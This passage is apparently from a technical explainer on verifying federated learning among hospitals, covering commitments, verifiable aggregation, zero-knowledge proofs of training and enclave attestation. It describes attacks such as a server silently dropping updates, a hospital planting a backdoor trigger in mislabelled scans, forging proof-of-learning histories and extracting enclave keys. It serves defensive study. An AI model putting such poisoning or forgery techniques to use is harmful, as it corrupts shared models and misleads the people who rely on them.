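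Federated learning software, which receives files and messages from other organisations in every round, has had similar flaws. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) describes one in FLARE, the company's federated learning toolkit. In versions before 2.7.2, a malicious message could lead to code execution, and the attacker needed only low-privilege access, which an ordinary consortium member might well have. NVIDIA rated the severity at 8.8 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted no exploitation by the day after publication.

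FedML, another federated learning library, had the same type of flaw in its server component. According to GCVE's *GHSA-2fpx-xrc2-7qf3* (2026), the vendor did not respond to the report, and Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting fedml package* (2026) listed no fixed version in April 2026.

A safer format, such as the widely used Safetensors, stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The software that reads it can still have bugs and needs updates, and the format does not help if the model comes with its own program code. The hospital should review and install such code separately instead of accepting it with each round's model.

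If a check fails, the hospital should keep the file unopened as evidence, tell the other members, and continue to use the last model that passed.

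## Verifying that the server combined the updates correctly

Suppose the server in the running example silently leaves out hospital B's update. A and C together contribute 200 + 600 = 800 over 7,000 records, so the average becomes 0.114 instead of 0.20. If the server sends this result to all three hospitals and logs its hash, their copies will match the log. No hospital can tell from the model alone that B's 3,000 records are missing.

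The hospitals need to check a total without seeing the values that went into it. The server could do the addition inside protected hardware, but cryptography lets the hospitals check the total even if the server is an ordinary machine.

### Hashes that combine like the updates

With an ordinary hash, knowing the hashes of 2 and 12 does not help anyone compute the hash of 14. A *homomorphic hash* is built so that the hash of a sum follows from the hashes of its parts. A toy version is

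$$H(x) = 5^x \bmod 23$$

which means raising 5 to the power $x$, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. Multiplying two powers of 5 adds their exponents, so $H(a) \times H(b)$ gives $H(a+b)$, again keeping only the remainder.

Counted in hundreds, the weighted updates of the three hospitals are 2, 12 and 6. The check runs as follows.

1. The hospitals publish the hashes of their updates: $H(2) = 2$, $H(12) = 18$ and $H(6) = 8$.
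2. The server announces the total, 20.
3. Each hospital multiplies the three hashes. The product is 288, which leaves a remainder of 12.
4. Each hospital computes $H(20)$, which is also 12, and accepts the total.

If the server drops B, it announces 8. But $H(8) = 16$, so the check fails. The hospitals can check the total number of records in the same way, which stops the server from dividing a correct sum by the wrong number.

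The toy version is insecure because its hash values repeat. $H(42)$ is also 12, so the server could announce 42 instead of 20 and pass the check. Real schemes use groups so large that nobody can feasibly find two totals with the same hash.

A large group still doesn't hide the updates, because anyone can hash a guess and compare it with the published value. Each hospital therefore mixes in a random number $r$, as with any commitment, and publishes $5^x \times 7^r \bmod 23$ instead. This is a small version of a *Pedersen commitment*, a standard way to commit to a number.

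| Hospital | Update, in hundreds | Plain hash | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Combined | 20 | 12 | 7 | 14 |

A's commitment is now 18, which is also the plain hash of 12, so no one can tell from it which update A holds. The hospitals send their random numbers through secure aggregation too, and the server publishes only the sum, 7. Anyone can then confirm that $5^{20} \times 7^7$ leaves a remainder of 14, as does the product of the commitments. A hospital could cheat if it knew which power of 5 equals 7. In the toy group, a short search finds that power, 19, but in a large group the search is infeasible.

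A real update has millions of parameters. A scheme can combine them into one short hash by raising a different base number to the power of each parameter and multiplying the results, but the computation grows with the number of parameters.

### When the check depends on a shared secret

VerifyNet, published in 2020, was one of the first systems to combine masked updates with a check on the server's total. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) lists it among several schemes in which participants agree on secret information that they must keep from the server. If the secret leaks, the server may be able to forge a result that passes the check.

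A simplified scheme shows why. The hospitals secretly agree on the numbers 3 and 5. Each sends its update $x$ and a check value $3x + 5$, both masked. The check values are 11, 41 and 23, which add up to 75. The server reports that the updates add up to 20, and the hospitals confirm that 3 × 20 + 3 × 5 is also 75. To pass off 8 as the total of the three updates, the server would need a total check value of 39, which it cannot work out without the secret numbers. But if even one hospital reveals them, the server can forge the check value.

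Such a check also cannot convince an outside auditor. The auditor needs the secret to run it, and even then can confirm only that the numbers fit, not that they are genuine, since anyone who knew the secret could have made them fit. The hospitals could even fabricate a failed round to accuse the server.

This objection does not apply to the scheme in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025). Each participant signs its update with its own secret key, and the server combines these signatures, called *homomorphic authenticators*, into one that is valid only for the correct total. An auditor can also check the combined signature, because doing so requires only the participants' public keys. However, the auditor has to trust whoever generated the system's public parameters.

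For a model with one million parameters, each participant needed 2.8 seconds to create its authenticators and about 10 milliseconds to check the result. Each authenticator is 0.28 kilobytes, and the tests used ten per model. These times exclude the time spent on secure aggregation and come from a server with 32 virtual processors.

Participants have to round their parameters, as they do for masking. Bottoni and colleagues found that rounding to four decimal places preserved accuracy. Rounding to two reduced accuracy from 79% to 10% on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs.

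EIFL, the system by Liao and colleagues, makes the check information public but creates it only after the server has fixed its answer.

1. The server adds the masked updates and returns the total, which still carries some of the masks.
2. Every participant hashes this masked total and expands the hash into the same list of random numbers, one per parameter.
3. Each participant multiplies its own parameters by these numbers and adds up the products. It masks the resulting check value, signs it and sends it to the others through the server.
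4. The participants remove the masks from the total and from the sum of the check values. They then multiply the total by the random numbers and compare.

With a single parameter and the random number 7, the hospitals' check values are 14, 84 and 42. Their sum is 140, which matches 7 × 20. A false total of 8 would give 7 × 8 = 56, which does not match. The server cannot choose a false total to suit the random numbers, because changing the total also changes the random numbers.

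With 20 participants and 100,000 parameters, the check added about 0.13 seconds of computation per participant and 1.6 kilobytes of traffic to the original 605 kilobytes. The protocol assumes that no participant helps the server cheat, because a participant that did could send a false check value that lets a wrong total pass.

The auditor objection applies only partly to EIFL. A participant must give the auditor the values that remove the masks, but all participants already hold these values, which reveal the total and not any single update. Unlike in the older schemes, a leak of these values would not let the server forge a total.

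### Who belongs in the total

Both newer schemes can still miss the dropped hospital if the server falsely reports who took part. EIFL guarantees the correct total for the participants that stayed online, and the check by Bottoni and colleagues uses the public keys of the participants counted as active in that round. If the server falsely reports that B went offline, A and C may check the total 8 against a list that names only them, and the check will pass.

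The list therefore has to come from the transcript, where B's signed submission would show that B took part. Lesaignoux and colleagues require this in their protocol. In each round, the verifier collects every validly signed submission published before the deadline and rejects any proof that leaves one out.

### Planted markers as a cheaper test

Cryptographic checks can become slow because they process every parameter. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* proposes avoiding this by using hidden backdoors to test how the combined model behaves.

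In each round, one participant secretly acts as the checker. It stamps a 2 × 2 pixel patch onto some of its own images and labels them all with the same wrong category. It then trains its local model to make this mistake and amplifies the effect on its update tenfold, since averaging with the other updates would otherwise dilute it. When the new shared model arrives, the checker tests it on the stamped images. If the model assigns at least 70% of them to the chosen category, the checker concludes that the server included its update.

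In tests on three image collections, the share stayed above 70% when the server was honest and fell to about 10% when it left out the checker's update. Later training erased the markers. After a final round on clean data, accuracy was close to that of ordinary federated learning.

The server does not know who the checker is, so it cannot simply include that one update and drop others. If it leaves out a share $\rho$ of the participants in each of $k$ rounds, the probability of catching it is

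$$1 - (1-\rho)^k$$

If the server leaves out one participant in ten each round, the chance of detecting it is 10% after one round, 65% after ten and over 99.99% after a hundred. A server that cheats in only one round will therefore usually go undetected, whereas a cryptographic check would almost certainly detect the cheating in that round.

The formula also assumes that each round's checker is drawn independently, but the paper's schedule is a fixed rotation. With ten hospitals, each one checks every tenth round, so a hospital is guaranteed to notice if the server drops its updates for ten consecutive rounds. However, the checker announces whether to accept the result, and if the server can identify who made the announcement, it can safely drop that hospital's updates for the nine rounds before its next check. To prevent this, the consortium would have to keep the announcements anonymous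 or reshuffle the order regularly.

The markers also cover less than a proof does. The experiments tested only cases where the server left out the checker's update. They do not show whether a marker would reveal a server that includes every participant's update but uses the wrong weights, or adds a change of its own. A missing marker is also weak evidence in a dispute, because a hospital could plant no marker and then accuse the server. Committing to the trigger in advance would prove that the hospital chose it, but not that the hospital trained its update to respond to it.

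The method's main attraction is speed. On ResNet-18, an image-recognition model with roughly 11 million parameters, it took 1.03 seconds per round and added no traffic, while LightVeriFL, a system based on homomorphic hashes, took 1,934 seconds. The advantage over newer cryptography may be much smaller. Bottoni and colleagues report that their method takes 2.8 seconds per million parameters. If the time grows in proportion to model size, their method would take about half a minute for ResNet-18, though on different hardware.

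### Proving more than a sum

Adding up hashes works only if the server combines updates by summing them and the checker can see the total. A zero-knowledge proof removes both restrictions. In zkFL, the system that records its commitments on Ethereum, the server proves in each round that its total matches the updates the participants committed to. Outsiders, such as the operators of a blockchain, can check the proof without seeing the model.

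If a consortium also wants the server to exclude suspicious updates before averaging, the server has to prove that it excluded the right ones. Many common filters take a lot of computation to prove because they sort the updates or compare every pair. Lesaignoux and colleagues chose a simpler filter based on *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely the directions of two updates match, from 1 (the same) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite).

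The running example's single parameter can only go up or down, so we add a second one to show how the filter works. Each hospital scales its update to length 1. The server adds the scaled updates to get a reference direction, here (1.2, 1.4), and compares each update with it.

| Hospital | Scaled update | Similarity to the reference | Result with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.65 | Accepted |
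| B | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.22 | Excluded |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.98 | Accepted |

To make this verifiable, each hospital publishes a commitment to every scaled parameter and one to the update's original length. The server, which sees the updates themselves, commits to a 1 for each update it accepts and a 0 for each it excludes. It proves that it applied the threshold correctly in assigning each 0 or 1. It also proves that it multiplied each update by its 0 or 1, added the results and divided by the number accepted, without revealing that number.

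The filter checks only the direction of an update. Accepted updates return to their original length before averaging, so an oversized update that points the right way would pass. Excluding one, such as B's 4.0 from the earlier example, would require a separate size limit. The basic rule also gives every accepted hospital equal weight, so a consortium that weights hospitals by record count would have to extend the proof.

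Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on three datasets with six kinds of poisoning, in which 10% to 40% of participants were malicious. Accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than without an attack. With their earlier filter, the loss was 1.8 points, but it is impractical for a server to prove that it used that filter. Taking the median of each parameter, a common defence, lost 2.8 points, and its use is harder to prove than the new filter's because it requires sorting. The new filter is not much better than the median at stopping poisoning, and its main advantage is that the server can prove it applied the filter.

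The server produced the proofs within minutes, and they took up hundreds of megabytes. Proving time and proof size both grow with the number of participants multiplied by the number of parameters. According to the paper, even proofs that take hours may be acceptable in medical imaging, where collecting and preparing the scans takes much longer than combining the updates.

### Exclusion only when something looks wrong

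A filter that runs in every round can discard honest updates even when nobody is attacking. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, propose a system called CustodianFL that filters only after a warning. The server first compares each participant's new model with the last shared model and with that participant's own earlier submission. If any similarity falls below a threshold, the server measures how far each new model is from the last shared one. It removes every model whose distance exceeds

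$$\mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average distance, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the distances vary, and $\lambda$ sets how strict the rule is.

The proof that the server followed this procedure is 128 bytes long, and checking it takes the same time however large the computation is. To keep the server's work manageable, the proof checks large matrix multiplications with a random vector, much as EIFL checks a total. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this reduces the number of multiplications from about a billion to on the order of a million.

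The proof can also hide the threshold from participants. In that case, they need evidence that the server used the agreed value, such as a commitment to it in the training specification. Otherwise the server could choose a threshold that excludes a particular hospital and still prove that it applied the rule correctly.

### When the correct rule excludes an honest hospital

Han and colleagues base this filtering step on the three-sigma rule, which usually treats values more than three standard deviations from the average as outliers. In a small consortium, this cut-off would never exclude anyone, because an extreme value also raises the standard deviation. Among ten values, for example, none can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations above the average. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 instead, which worked best in tests where 40% of participants were malicious.

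With this value, the filter can remove many honest participants. If their distances follow a normal distribution, about 31% of them lie above the cut-off. Suppose a false alarm triggers the filter when three honest hospitals have distances of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The cut-off is 1.12, so the server removes the third hospital, although its model is only slightly further away than the other two.

The filter by Lesaignoux and colleagues has a similar weakness if the consortium uses the average similarity as the threshold. Unless all similarities are equal, at least one participant is below average, and Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that this could exclude up to half of the honest participants. They describe an additional test for whether the updates form two groups, but the reported experiments used a fixed threshold instead.

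In the example with two parameters, B might be a poisoner or a children's hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's. Either way, its similarity would be 0.22 and the proof would be valid. If the server excludes the children's hospital in every round, the shared model never includes its updates and may work poorly for its patients.

Planted markers can make this worse because the checker amplifies its marker tenfold, so a filter may reject its update as an attack. The checker would then find its marker missing and blame a server that had followed the rules.

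Before adopting a filter, a consortium can run it on several rounds without applying the result, to see which hospitals it would exclude. The consortium can also publish exclusions. Lesaignoux and colleagues keep them secret, but note that publishing them would make verification simpler. In a consortium of named hospitals, publishing them also lets an excluded hospital object and explain why its data is different.

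## Verifying another participant's update without seeing its data

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates an auditor would want to inspect. In the running example, the server receives 69,588 from hospital B if B's update is 0.4 and 80,388 if it is 4.0, and neither number looks suspicious.

Removing the masks would expose information about B's patients and still would not show how B produced the update. B can instead keep the update hidden and provide evidence about it. A commitment to the dataset takes the least work, a proof that the update stays within a limit takes more, and checks on the training itself take the most.

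### Committing to a dataset

Before training, B builds a Merkle tree over its 3,000 records and publishes the root in the transcript. Each leaf is a commitment to one record, made by hashing the record with a random value. Zhang and Yu describe an early scheme in which participants periodically stored such a root on a blockchain, and the server compared disputed data with it.

B can later open a single leaf to show an auditor that it registered a particular scan. B hands over the scan, its random value and at most 12 hashes (384 bytes). The other records stay hidden.

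Proving that a record is absent is harder, because in an ordinary tree the record could be in any leaf. To make this possible, B can give each patient a fixed position calculated from the patient's identifier. When a patient withdraws consent, B publishes a new root and shows that the patient's position is now empty. This check does not detect a copy of the record that B has filed under another identifier.

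An empty position also does not prove that B stopped using the record, since B could train on records outside the tree. The evidence about training has to rule this out. In one method, described by Rizzini and colleagues, B commits to every *batch*, the small group of records used in one training step, and proves in zero knowledge that no batch contains the withdrawn record.

Models from earlier rounds will still reflect the withdrawn record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) suggests proving that the trainer replayed the affected steps without that record. But in a consortium, the other hospitals have since continued training from the affected model, so they would have to repeat that training too.

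Data commitments add little computing time. Rizzini and colleagues list a system called VPFL, in which a participant training a small digit-recognition network needed 26 milliseconds per round to produce the evidence, and checking it took 39 milliseconds.

But a commitment does not show that the records are genuine. B could invent patients, mislabel scans or enter one record a hundred times, and the random values would make the copies look different. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, write that commitments combined with proofs can ensure the "authenticity and integrity" of training data. These methods ensure integrity in the sense that B cannot swap the data later, but authenticity requires evidence from outside the system. An auditor with lawful access could check opened leaves against patient files, or a scanner could sign each image when it takes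 it.

### Proving that an update stays within a limit

A consortium can limit the largest value in an update, which mathematicians call its $L_\infty$ norm. It can also limit the length of the whole update, the $L_2$ norm:

$$\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_m^2}$$

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) adds such limits to secure aggregation. Each participant commits to its update and to its total mask, then sends three zero-knowledge proofs with the masked update.

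1. The masked update really is the committed update plus the committed mask.
2. Every value in the update is small enough that the sum of all updates cannot wrap around.
3. The update obeys the consortium's own rule, such as a limit on its length.

Suppose B must prove that its hidden update lies between −1 and 1. If we count in tenths and add 10, the permitted values run from 0 to 20, and B's 0.4 becomes 14. For any whole number $x$, the product $x(20-x)$ is negative if $x$ lies outside this range and zero or positive otherwise. To prove that the product isn't negative, ACORN uses the fact that four times a non-negative whole number, plus one, is always a sum of three squares.

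| | B's update is 0.4 | B's update is 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted value $x$ | 14 | 50 |
| $c = x(20-x)$ | 84 | −1,500 |
| $4c+1$ | 337 | −5,999 |
| As three squares | 18² + 3² + 2² | Impossible |

B proves that it knows three suitable numbers without revealing them or $x$. Cryptographic arithmetic wraps around at a very large number, which could make −5,999 pass for a positive value. Bell and colleagues therefore add a rough proof that all the numbers are far too small to wrap around.

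The three proofs leave one way to cheat. B could commit to the permitted contribution of 1,200 (0.4 × 3,000 records) and to a mask that is 10,800 higher than the one it agreed on with the others. Its masked value would be 80,388, the same as if it had submitted 4.0, and all three proofs would pass. But the hospitals' masks would no longer cancel, so the participants also jointly prove that their committed masks add up to the total the server removes.

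This joint proof does not show which hospital changed its mask. In the basic version, ACORN-detect, the server can only abandon the round, so one hospital could block training repeatedly without being identified. *Armadillo* (2025) likewise describes ACORN-detect as unable to guarantee a result. The joint proof is also a live exchange with the server, so a recording would not convince an auditor who suspects that the server and the hospitals staged it.

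A second version, ACORN-robust, makes both members of each pair commit to the mask they share. If the commitments differ, the server can find the cheating participant and remove its update. This takes several extra rounds of messages, and the security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol. Bell and colleagues did not measure the speed of ACORN-robust.

ACORN-detect was timed on a laptop in four training tasks with 500 participants. The table gives the time each participant needed per round, including its local training.

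| Network | Parameters | Secure aggregation only | With a limit on every value | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19,000 | 1.2 s | 6.6 s | 5.4 s |
| LeNet-5, for small photographs | 62,000 | 0.9 s | 18.3 s | 17.4 s |
| ResNet-20, for small photographs | 273,000 | 20.9 s | 96.6 s | 75.6 s |
| Text model (Shakespeare) | 818,000 | 284.6 s | 510.4 s | 225.8 s |

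Rizzini and colleagues list 3.9 seconds for the MNIST network instead of 5.4. Their other three figures match the added times in the table, so the lower number may come from a different version of the measurements.

Generating the proofs for about a million parameters with 16-bit values took 285 seconds on a laptop. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 11 million would need roughly 50 minutes per round on the same laptop. Hospitals have faster machines, but the delay would still be noticeable for a medium-sized image model.

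ACORN's main advance is that it increased traffic by at most 5%. An earlier system, *RoFL* (2021), makes participants commit to every parameter separately. For 262,000 parameters, each participant had to send 51 megabytes to prove a limit on every value, which is 48 times the size of the plain update. Proving a limit on the update's length took 75 megabytes, or 72 times the size. The server then needed 19 to 20 seconds per participant to check the proofs and combine the commitments. A hospital can easily upload 51 megabytes, but at the same ratio, 11 million parameters would require about 2 gigabytes per round.

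Checking only a random selection of parameters, as the system zPROBE does, takes less computation. Bell and colleagues reject this approach because an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few parameters by a large amount.

### How much damage a limit still allows

Suppose ten participants have equal weight and no update may be longer than 1. Each contributes a tenth of the average, so one bad update can move the shared model by at most 0.1 in a round. But the attacker can push in the same direction every time. After 50 rounds, its contributions can add up to

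$$50 \times \frac{1}{10} \times 1 = 5$$

The final model will usually have moved less than this, because the honest participants train on the shifted model and tend to pull it back. They may not pull it back if the problem doesn't show up in their own data, as with a backdoor.

When participants have unequal weights, the same limit allows some of them more influence than others. Hospital B holds 30% of the records in the running example, so a limit of 1 still lets it raise the average from 0.20 to 0.38. If B overstates its record count, its influence grows further. The consortium therefore has to apply the limit to each update after weighting or fix the weights in advance.

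A limit that suits the first rounds may also be too high later, because honest updates tend to shrink as the model improves, while the attacker can keep sending updates as large as the limit allows. The training specification can lower the limit over time, but a hospital with unusual patients may then have to shrink an honest update to meet it.

Bell and colleagues review several experiments on these limits. One study of seven attacks found that the limits could recover more than 20 percentage points of lost accuracy. Another concluded that they were enough to protect real networks of phones against attackers who only want to make the model worse. *RoFL* found that attackers who persistently targeted rare inputs still succeeded. The result for phones may not apply to hospitals, because one dishonest member of a ten-hospital consortium makes up a tenth of the participants.

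### Why free-riders pass simple tests

An upper limit on an update doesn't require the participant to have done any training, so a fabricated update can pass. Statistical tests for free-riders can't be used under secure aggregation because they need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

Some systems instead require proof of a good result. In VerifBFL, which Rizzini and colleagues include in their survey, a participant proves that its model reaches a certain accuracy. For a small digit network, generating the proof took 82 seconds and checking it took 0.6 seconds. They suggest that even a proof of accuracy arguably prevents free-riding. That seems too optimistic, because a free-rider can submit the shared model it has just received, which is already accurate. The consortium could require an improvement in every round, but honest participants may also fail to improve the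 model near the end of training.

Wang and colleagues instead have the server train a benchmark model on its own small, clean dataset and send it to every participant. Each participant then proves how closely its model matches the benchmark in direction, and only those with the best scores upload their models. This reduces traffic, but a free-rider could copy the benchmark and get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues assume that all participants train honestly and leave the proof of that to other methods. Their ranking could also penalise a children's hospital if the server's data comes mostly from adults.

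A reliable test for free-riding therefore has to examine the training.

### Re-running a sample of the training steps

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the hospital takes a batch of records, calculates how the parameters should change and updates them. Another computer given the same model and batch should get nearly the same result, so a checker can repeat a few steps instead of the whole run.

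1. The hospital commits to its dataset, and the consortium publishes a random seed that determines which records go into each batch.
2. The hospital trains, saves the model after every step, and commits to all the saved models.
3. Only then does the checker choose steps at random.
4. For each chosen step, the checker starts from the saved model before it, repeats the calculation on the right batch, and compares the result with the next saved model.

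The order matters because a hospital that knew the chosen steps in advance could perform only those steps. The seed stops the hospital from picking convenient batches. TrustFL, one of the systems Zhang and Yu describe, also requires different training data in every round, so an update copied from an earlier round will not match.

The formula for planted markers also applies here. If the hospital fakes a share $f$ of its steps, $k$ random checks catch it with probability $1-(1-f)^k$. If it fakes a tenth of the steps, 20 checks catch it with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, and 44 checks raise this to 99%. A free-rider who skips all training fails the first check. Skipping a tenth of the work would save little and carry a high risk of exposure, so sampling is a strong deterrent for participants who only want to avoid computation.

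Checking random training steps is much weaker against poisoning, because an attacker can perform 999 steps honestly and insert its change in one more. Twenty random checks would have only a 2% chance of finding that step. A limit on the finished update can at least cap the damage.

The checker needs the records in the chosen batches, and the saved models can reveal as much about those records as an update does. An auditor can repeat the steps inside the hospital, under its confidentiality rules. Protected hardware can also repeat them without showing the data to its operator. Rizzini and colleagues describe a system by Li and colleagues that repeats selected parts of the training partly in protected hardware at the server. This took about 21 seconds for an image network called VGG19. The hospital does not need special hardware for this system, but its encrypted records have to leave the building,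 which the consortium's rules may forbid.

### How attackers forged proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced *proof-of-learning* in 2021, originally as evidence of who had trained a model. The trainer saves intermediate models and a record of the batches, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps. The verifier has to accept small differences because graphics processors do not always produce identical results from the same calculation.

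Attackers can exploit this tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) showed how an attacker who has only the finished model can forge a training history for it. The attacker makes up intermediate models, then slightly alters the training inputs until repeating each training step produces a result close enough to the next model. This can take less computation than real training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) found further weaknesses and argued that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks train.

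A consortium can make this forgery harder by requiring hospitals to commit to their datasets before they receive the round's starting model, because the forger needs to adjust the data after choosing the intermediate models. Akgül and colleagues also favour fixing the data and the course of training in advance. The protection weakens if a hospital may register new records in every round, because it can then prepare them for the model it has just received. Even with fixed data, the tolerance remains, and a dishonest hospital could hide small deviations within it over many steps.

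### Proving every training step

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, a participant can prove that it calculated each training step correctly without showing its records to a checker. For example, a model might have a single parameter, currently 1, and multiply its input by that parameter. Hospital A has a record with the input 2 and the correct answer 3, and the agreed step size is 0.1.

| What A calculates | Result |
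|---|---|
| Prediction: parameter × input | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Error: prediction − correct answer | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Gradient: error × input | −1 × 2 = −2 |
| New parameter: old parameter − step size × gradient | 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2 |

A proves that the record is in its committed dataset, that each of the four lines follows from the values before it, and that it committed to the new parameter. The checker sees only the commitments. The next step must start from this step's committed result. A's update is the difference between the last model and the first, here 0.2. A cannot produce a valid chain of calculations from the registered records to an invented update.

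A real network performs millions or billions of such operations per step. Proof systems handle additions and multiplications of whole numbers well, so the trainer has to round its decimals and find workarounds for other operations. For example, replacing negative values with zero is a common operation that is easy to compute but awkward to prove. A training step also needs a second pass through the network to calculate the changes. Rizzini and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about a hundred times as much work as proving a single prediction.

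They also cite a 2024 paper by Abbaszadeh and colleagues for proof times of 6 to 22 minutes per step on medium-sized image networks. With 3,000 records in batches of 32, hospital B would need 94 steps to go through its data once. At that speed, the proofs would take 9 to 35 hours for one pass and 20 to 72 days for fifty rounds of one pass each.

Systems that cover complete training in a federated setting have therefore used very small models. One system in the survey, zkPPFL, trained a network to classify iris flowers using 75 examples. It went through them 1,200 times and required a separate proof for each use of an example, for a total of 90,000 proofs.

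Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. According to Rizzini and colleagues, the best systems verify training in less than a second for models of around ten million parameters. New methods can also merge the proof of each step into a running proof, so checking time does not grow with the number of steps. The hospital must still do the work of producing the proofs.

Hospitals could combine these proofs with sampling. B would commit to all 94 steps, then prove only 20 that the checker chooses afterwards. At 6 to 22 minutes per proof, this would take 2 to 7 hours instead of 9 to 35, and the checker would not need to see any records. The chance of catching a hospital that fakes a tenth of its steps would be about 88%, as before.

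Some proof systems also need a trusted party to create their keys. If that party keeps certain secret values from the setup, it can forge proofs, so the consortium has to decide who creates the keys.

### Whether small adapters make the proofs affordable

Organisations often adapt a large language model without changing its original parameters. With a method called LoRA, they add two narrow matrices, together called an *adapter*, to a layer and train only those. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has about 16.8 million parameters. An adapter of width 8 for that layer has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, 256 times fewer.

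The proof does not take 256 times less computation, because it still has to cover running each record through the original layers and tracing the errors back. The trainer needs these calculations to find out how the adapter should change, even though the original parameters stay the same. The adapter reduces the computation mainly because there are fewer parameters to update and commit to.

Akgül and colleagues report generating proofs of adapter training in 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for texts of up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes and took less than 0.2 seconds to check. Rizzini and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that adapters make verifiable training possible at the scale of large language models.

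This conclusion is premature. The paper is a preprint, and its training settings list the adapter widths and batch size but not the language model. It describes the proof system only as "a modern SNARK/STARK stack", which covers two broad families of proofs. Without these details, other researchers cannot try to reproduce the reported times or tell how large a model they apply to.

The total proving time also depends heavily on whether a "step" means a whole batch or a single text. The largest dataset in the paper contains 200,000 examples, and the batch size is 64, so one pass takes 3,125 batches. Proving that pass would take about 15 to 27 hours if the reported time covers a whole batch, or 39 to 72 days if it covers a single text.

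To keep the proofs manageable, Akgül and colleagues also approximate some of the model's operations and round its numbers. They acknowledge that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee. For federated training, they propose that participants prove only a small selection of steps and that the server check a random part of those proofs.

Adapters are a promising way to reduce the computation these proofs require, but a consortium should ask for a test on its own model and hardware before making the proofs a condition of membership.

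### Honest training on bad data

An attacker can pass all these checks by altering its data before training starts. Suppose hospital B wants the shared model to miss tumours whenever a scan has a small mark in one corner. B adds the mark to 150 scans that show tumours and labels them healthy. It then commits to all 3,000 records and trains exactly as agreed.

Every leaf that B opens matches the published root. The update stays within the limit because B has no need to exaggerate it. A checker who repeats the training steps gets the same results, and a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run is valid. Better proofs of training would not help, because B trained correctly, and such proofs can establish that B used the label "healthy" but not whether the patient was healthy.

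The other hospitals can still look for the backdoor in the shared model. If they find signs of one, B's commitment prevents it from replacing the altered scans with clean ones. An auditor with lawful access can then choose leaves at random and compare them with the original patient files. The altered scans make up 5% of B's records, so a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

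## Evidence from trusted hardware

Hospital B could need weeks to produce a cryptographic proof of fifty rounds of training. Trusted hardware can produce evidence about the same training while slowing it by a few percent, but anyone who relies on that evidence has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

### How remote attestation works

Suppose the server combines the updates inside a trusted execution environment, or *enclave*. Before hospital A sends its update, it wants evidence that the enclave contains the agreed program. *Remote attestation* provides this evidence in four steps.

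1. The processor hashes the program, its settings and its starting state as it loads them. The result is the *measurement*.
2. A sends the server a fresh random number, the *challenge*.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the challenge. The enclave can add data of its own, such as a public key that it has just created.
4. A checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that the challenge is its own, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

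Rizzini and colleagues write the first and third steps as

$$m = H(\text{code} \,\|\, \text{settings} \,\|\, \text{starting state}), \qquad q = \text{Sign}(m \,\|\, \text{challenge} \,\|\, \text{data})$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings. If the operator alters the program, $m$ changes. If it resends yesterday's attestation, the challenge is wrong.

A then encrypts its update with the enclave's public key, so the operator can forward it but cannot read it. The enclave decrypts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 and releases only the average, 0.20. Because the enclave has each update in plaintext, it can also reject a 4.0 from B. A server that receives only masked values would need extra proofs to do this.

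A needs a trustworthy source for the expected measurement. If A takes it from the operator, the attestation shows only that the server runs whatever the operator chose. Someone independent has to be able to read the source code. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system that collects statistics from users' devices. The operator publishes the enclave's code and the program's hash in advance, and each device checks the attestation before sending any data.

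Publishing the source code is not enough, because the processor measures the compiled program. Compiling the same source twice can produce different files, for instance if the compiler inserts the date or a folder name. A *reproducible build* fixes the compiler version and all other inputs, so anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical file and therefore the same measurement. Without one, an auditor could approve harmless source code while the server ran a program compiled from something else.

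### Attesting every task

An ordinary attestation describes a program when it starts, but an auditor wants to know what happened in round 12. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) points out that attestation usually does not cover the training data either. Hospital B could pass the check at the start and later skip the step that removes personal information from its records.

Ordinary attestation also depends on secrets inside the enclave not leaking. *Side-channel attacks* recover these secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or memory access pattern. If B extracts the key that protects its enclave's connection to the server, B can send made-up updates that appear to come from the enclave.

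Guo and colleagues therefore propose the *exclave*, an environment that protects only integrity. Its operator can read everything inside but cannot change it. The only secret is the signing key, which a separate security processor holds and never releases to software. After each task, the exclave obtains a signed record containing hashes of the task's code, inputs and outputs. Round 12 would produce these records for hospital A and the server.

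| Task | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A trains | Round 11 model, A's dataset | A's update |
| A adds noise | A's update | A's noisy update |
| Server combines | Noisy updates from A, B and C | Combined update |
| Server updates the model | Combined update | Round 12 model |

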